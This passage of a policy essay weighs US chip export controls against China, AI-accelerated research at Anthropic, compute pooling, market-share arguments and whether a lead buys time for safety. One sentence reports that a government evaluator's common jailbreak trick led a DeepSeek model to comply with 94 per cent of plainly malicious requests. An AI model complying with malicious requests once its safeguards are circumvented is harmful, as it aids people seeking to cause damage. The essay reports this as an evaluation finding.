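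Secrecy could make up some of the difference between a lag of eight months and one of 24. If methods improve tenfold a year and Chinese developers learn each new one six months late, their lag grows from eight months to 12. A 24-month lag would require a delay of two years, which is hard to imagine while researchers publish papers and change jobs.

### If China pools its chips

The AI Futures Project also expected compute to decide the contest, but it predicted a much smaller lead. In *AI 2027*, China trails by only three to six months through 2028, although the United States has five times as much compute. The group's *Why America Wins* explains that the Chinese government gathers two thirds of the country's chips, or 10 per cent of the world's, into a single project. The leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent, at most twice the Chinese project's share.

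Recent counts suggest this is possible in theory. Two thirds of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted is about 1.9 million, slightly more than the 1.7 million that Epoch AI derives from OpenAI's data centre disclosures. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* likewise treats China's ability to centralise enough compute as more important than the national totals.

Pooling those chips would be difficult, because more than a third are in data centres abroad and many of the rest are weak or poorly connected. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American laboratory does, while competing fiercely with one another. China's share of the world's compute also does not seem to be growing. But a national project would not need to match the total compute of the United States. If its leaders cared only about building one very good model, they could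 accept worse service for everybody else.

The forecasters thought the lead would last for a time that depended on how strictly the chip restrictions were enforced. With weak enforcement, they expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, they thought the United States could hold a large lead until 2035 or later. They conceded that if AI takes off only in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position because it will have more of its own chips and plenty of electricity.

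### Whether AI research makes a lead compound

Anthropic argues that a compute advantage will become more valuable as AI models take over more of the work of improving AI. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

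The estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the main index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The two figures may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress.

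METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

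Anthropic had been more cautious in public, announcing in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. A doubling of which AI explains four fifths, measured logarithmically, gives the same number:

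2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The forecasters now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their forecasts rest on several extrapolations, with central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but METR's estimate influenced them most. If the true acceleration were 1.4-fold, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3-fold, and much of the case for moving the forecasts earlier would disappear.

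Faster American research widens the lead only if Chinese research speeds up less. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues take AI's contribution in May 2026 to have been 1.2-fold. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and so get that much help today. Over a year at these rates, progress measured in months at the historical pace would be

United States: 12 × 1.7 = 20.4

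China: 12 × 1.2 = 14.4

The gap would widen by six months' worth of progress, roughly doubling the initial lag. If Chinese developers could use equally good AI research assistants, the gap would not widen. Anthropic itself accuses them of using American models to speed up their research, so controlling access to models could matter as much as controlling chips.

Chips still limit how much automated researchers can achieve. In the AI Futures Project's model, a thousandfold increase in research talent, with each artificial researcher as good as the best humans, sped up progress only 25-fold because the researchers shared a fixed supply of compute for their experiments. This supports Anthropic's claim that automation will make compute more valuable, though the figure comes from a model and nobody has observed such a speedup.

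The work that people still have to do limits the gains too. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, even instant programming can at most double the researcher's output. Kwa, a METR researcher, treats research output as depending on both labour and compute, so making researchers faster does not speed up research by as much.

Theft could undo a compounding lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that does research, and perhaps the finished model. Denying China chips would still help then, because a country with a seventh of the compute could run only about a seventh as many copies of the model.

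### How soon a lead would matter

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect models to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace at which AI changes society. New drugs, for example, must go through years of clinical trials however quickly AI discovers them. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. The newest models may do better, and the tests do not conflict with METR's result, which concerns well-specified tasks. But the tests cast doubt on the inference that faster progress on such tasks will lead to a fully automated researcher within a year.

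Ding makes a similar argument from history. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. OpenAI recently found that even a team of three engineers had to reorganise its work around AI agents, and the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a one-year lead in 2028 is worth much less, and any boost that chip denial gives to Chinese chipmaking has more time to take effect.

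Anthropic replies that an army could put a new AI capability into use "in weeks, not years". That seems too fast for most military uses, and Ding considers the evidence from drones in Ukraine overstated. That speed is more plausible for hacking, which needs few people and no new factories. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with its Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. An eight-month lead could therefore matter a great deal in cybersecurity but have little effect on the economy.

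Compute also gives an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best model. RAND compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on a country's computing power, so a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many, even if its rival's models are equally good. This is perhaps a stronger reason to deny China chips than the lag between models, since a tenfold advantage in numbers does not shrink when methods spread. Kapoor and colleagues would presumably answer that companies must first find useful work for the virtual employees.

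### Winning as market share

Another American view is that the United States wins if the world runs on American chips and models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and officials who favoured sales to China have argued for this view. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended letting China buy Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Chinese companies that buy American chips have less reason to buy Huawei's, so Huawei earns less and fewer developers write software for its products. Brookings published a related argument that Washington should not risk American companies' advantage in world markets in a "misguided effort" to hold back Chinese technology.

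The two camps share more assumptions than their quarrel suggests.

| Question | Supporters of chip denial | Supporters of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Are American AI chips better than Chinese ones? | Yes | Yes |
| Should American AI spread abroad? | Yes | Yes |
| Does China already have enough compute for leading models? | No | Yes, according to Huang |
| Would American chips replace Huawei's in China? | No, they would mostly add to them | Yes, at least partly |
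| What matters most? | Having the best models | Having the most users and customers |

Evidence could settle the questions about China's compute and about which chips American sales would replace. At present it favours supporters of chip denial, because Chinese developers say they lack chips and Huawei can sell all it makes. The last question is about goals. Someone who cares most about who has the best model should oppose a sale that helps a Chinese developer train it, even if Huawei loses a customer, while someone who cares most about market share could accept a smaller lead to keep that customer buying American chips.

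Supporters of chip denial also argue that selling American chips to China would fail by the standard of market share, which Feith would apply to cloud services, models, applications and data centres as well as chips. In Anthropic's second scenario, China can export its own older chips because American chips meet demand in China. This is plausible while Huawei cannot make enough chips for both China and export. It also implies that strict controls protect American companies in other foreign markets but give Huawei the Chinese market.

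Some proposals fall between the two positions. AI Frontiers describes allowing exports while keeping a favourable ratio of American to Chinese compute. Limiting chip quality alone would not preserve that ratio, because Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, with over twice the computing power of everything Huawei will make this year. ChinaTalk reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, once proposed capping China's total computing power at 10 per cent of America's. By the lag formula, that cap would preserve a lead of about eight months. Moolenaar later introduced a bill to allow exports only of chips up to 10 per cent better than those China can make at scale. This limit is easier to check but does not cap China's total computing power.

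The United States has not settled on a goal. The Institute for Security and Technology found that US policy gave mixed signals about its aims in January 2026, when officials reopened H200 sales while Congress moved to restrict remote access. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers as more concerned with efficient models, wide adoption and AI in machines such as robots than with being first to reach human-level AI. They chose these priorities partly because chips and capital were scarce. China might do well by its own standard even if American models stay ahead.

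### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate AI. It adds that Chinese developers already take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by last year. When CAISI used a common trick to get around models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is good evidence that Chinese safeguards were weaker, but it does not show whether a larger lead would make American companies more careful.

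A lead gives developers time they can spend on safety. If American models are eight months ahead, American companies could all stop for eight months before a Chinese developer caught up. One company acting alone would have much less time, because its closest rivals are usually American too. Brinsa reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, but METR found in the following weeks that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Without a binding rule or an agreement among themselves, American companies may use a lead over China to race one another.

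Ding doubts that a large lead is necessarily safer and cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the model, when teams do not know how far their rivals have progressed, adding competitors makes a race more dangerous at low levels of capability but less dangerous at higher ones. This result concerns the number of competitors, so it is only indirect evidence about the size of a lead.

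A stronger objection is that chip denial makes cooperation harder. Ding points out that an agreement on AI might rely on chips that can help verify how their owners use them, and China has little reason to accept such chips from a country that is trying to withhold chips from it. *AI 2040*, a later scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. No forecast of the American lead comes close to ten years, so a delay of that length would need China's consent.

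Anthropic expects a large lead to give Washington more influence in such talks. The 2025 dispute over Chinese companies' subsidiaries partly supports both sides, because the American rule provoked retaliation but also gave Washington something to suspend in return for relief. Controls can therefore help in a negotiation if Washington is willing to trade them away, which will be difficult for a government that regards the compute gap as the basis of its security.

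The AI Futures Project would prefer that the United States and China stop racing and agree on rules for AI, but it thinks anyone who wants America to win should make enforcing the chip controls a top priority.

### What Anthropic and Nvidia stand to gain

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain if China were denied advanced chips, and it might also gain as a buyer of scarce computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that Anthropic published its scenarios during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. Warnings about powerful AI can impress investors as well as regulators, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it proposed an industry-wide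 pause.

Anthropic supports limits on Nvidia's sales because it sees AI as a strategic asset, and the same reasoning now limits Anthropic's own sales. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum.

Nvidia earns revenue from every chip it sells in China, and Chinese developers who write software for its chips are more likely to buy the next generation. Huang's claim that China already has enough compute serves Nvidia's interest because it implies that further sales would do little harm. But Chinese companies have ordered 2 million H200s, and they would be unlikely to have placed those orders if they had all the computing power they needed.
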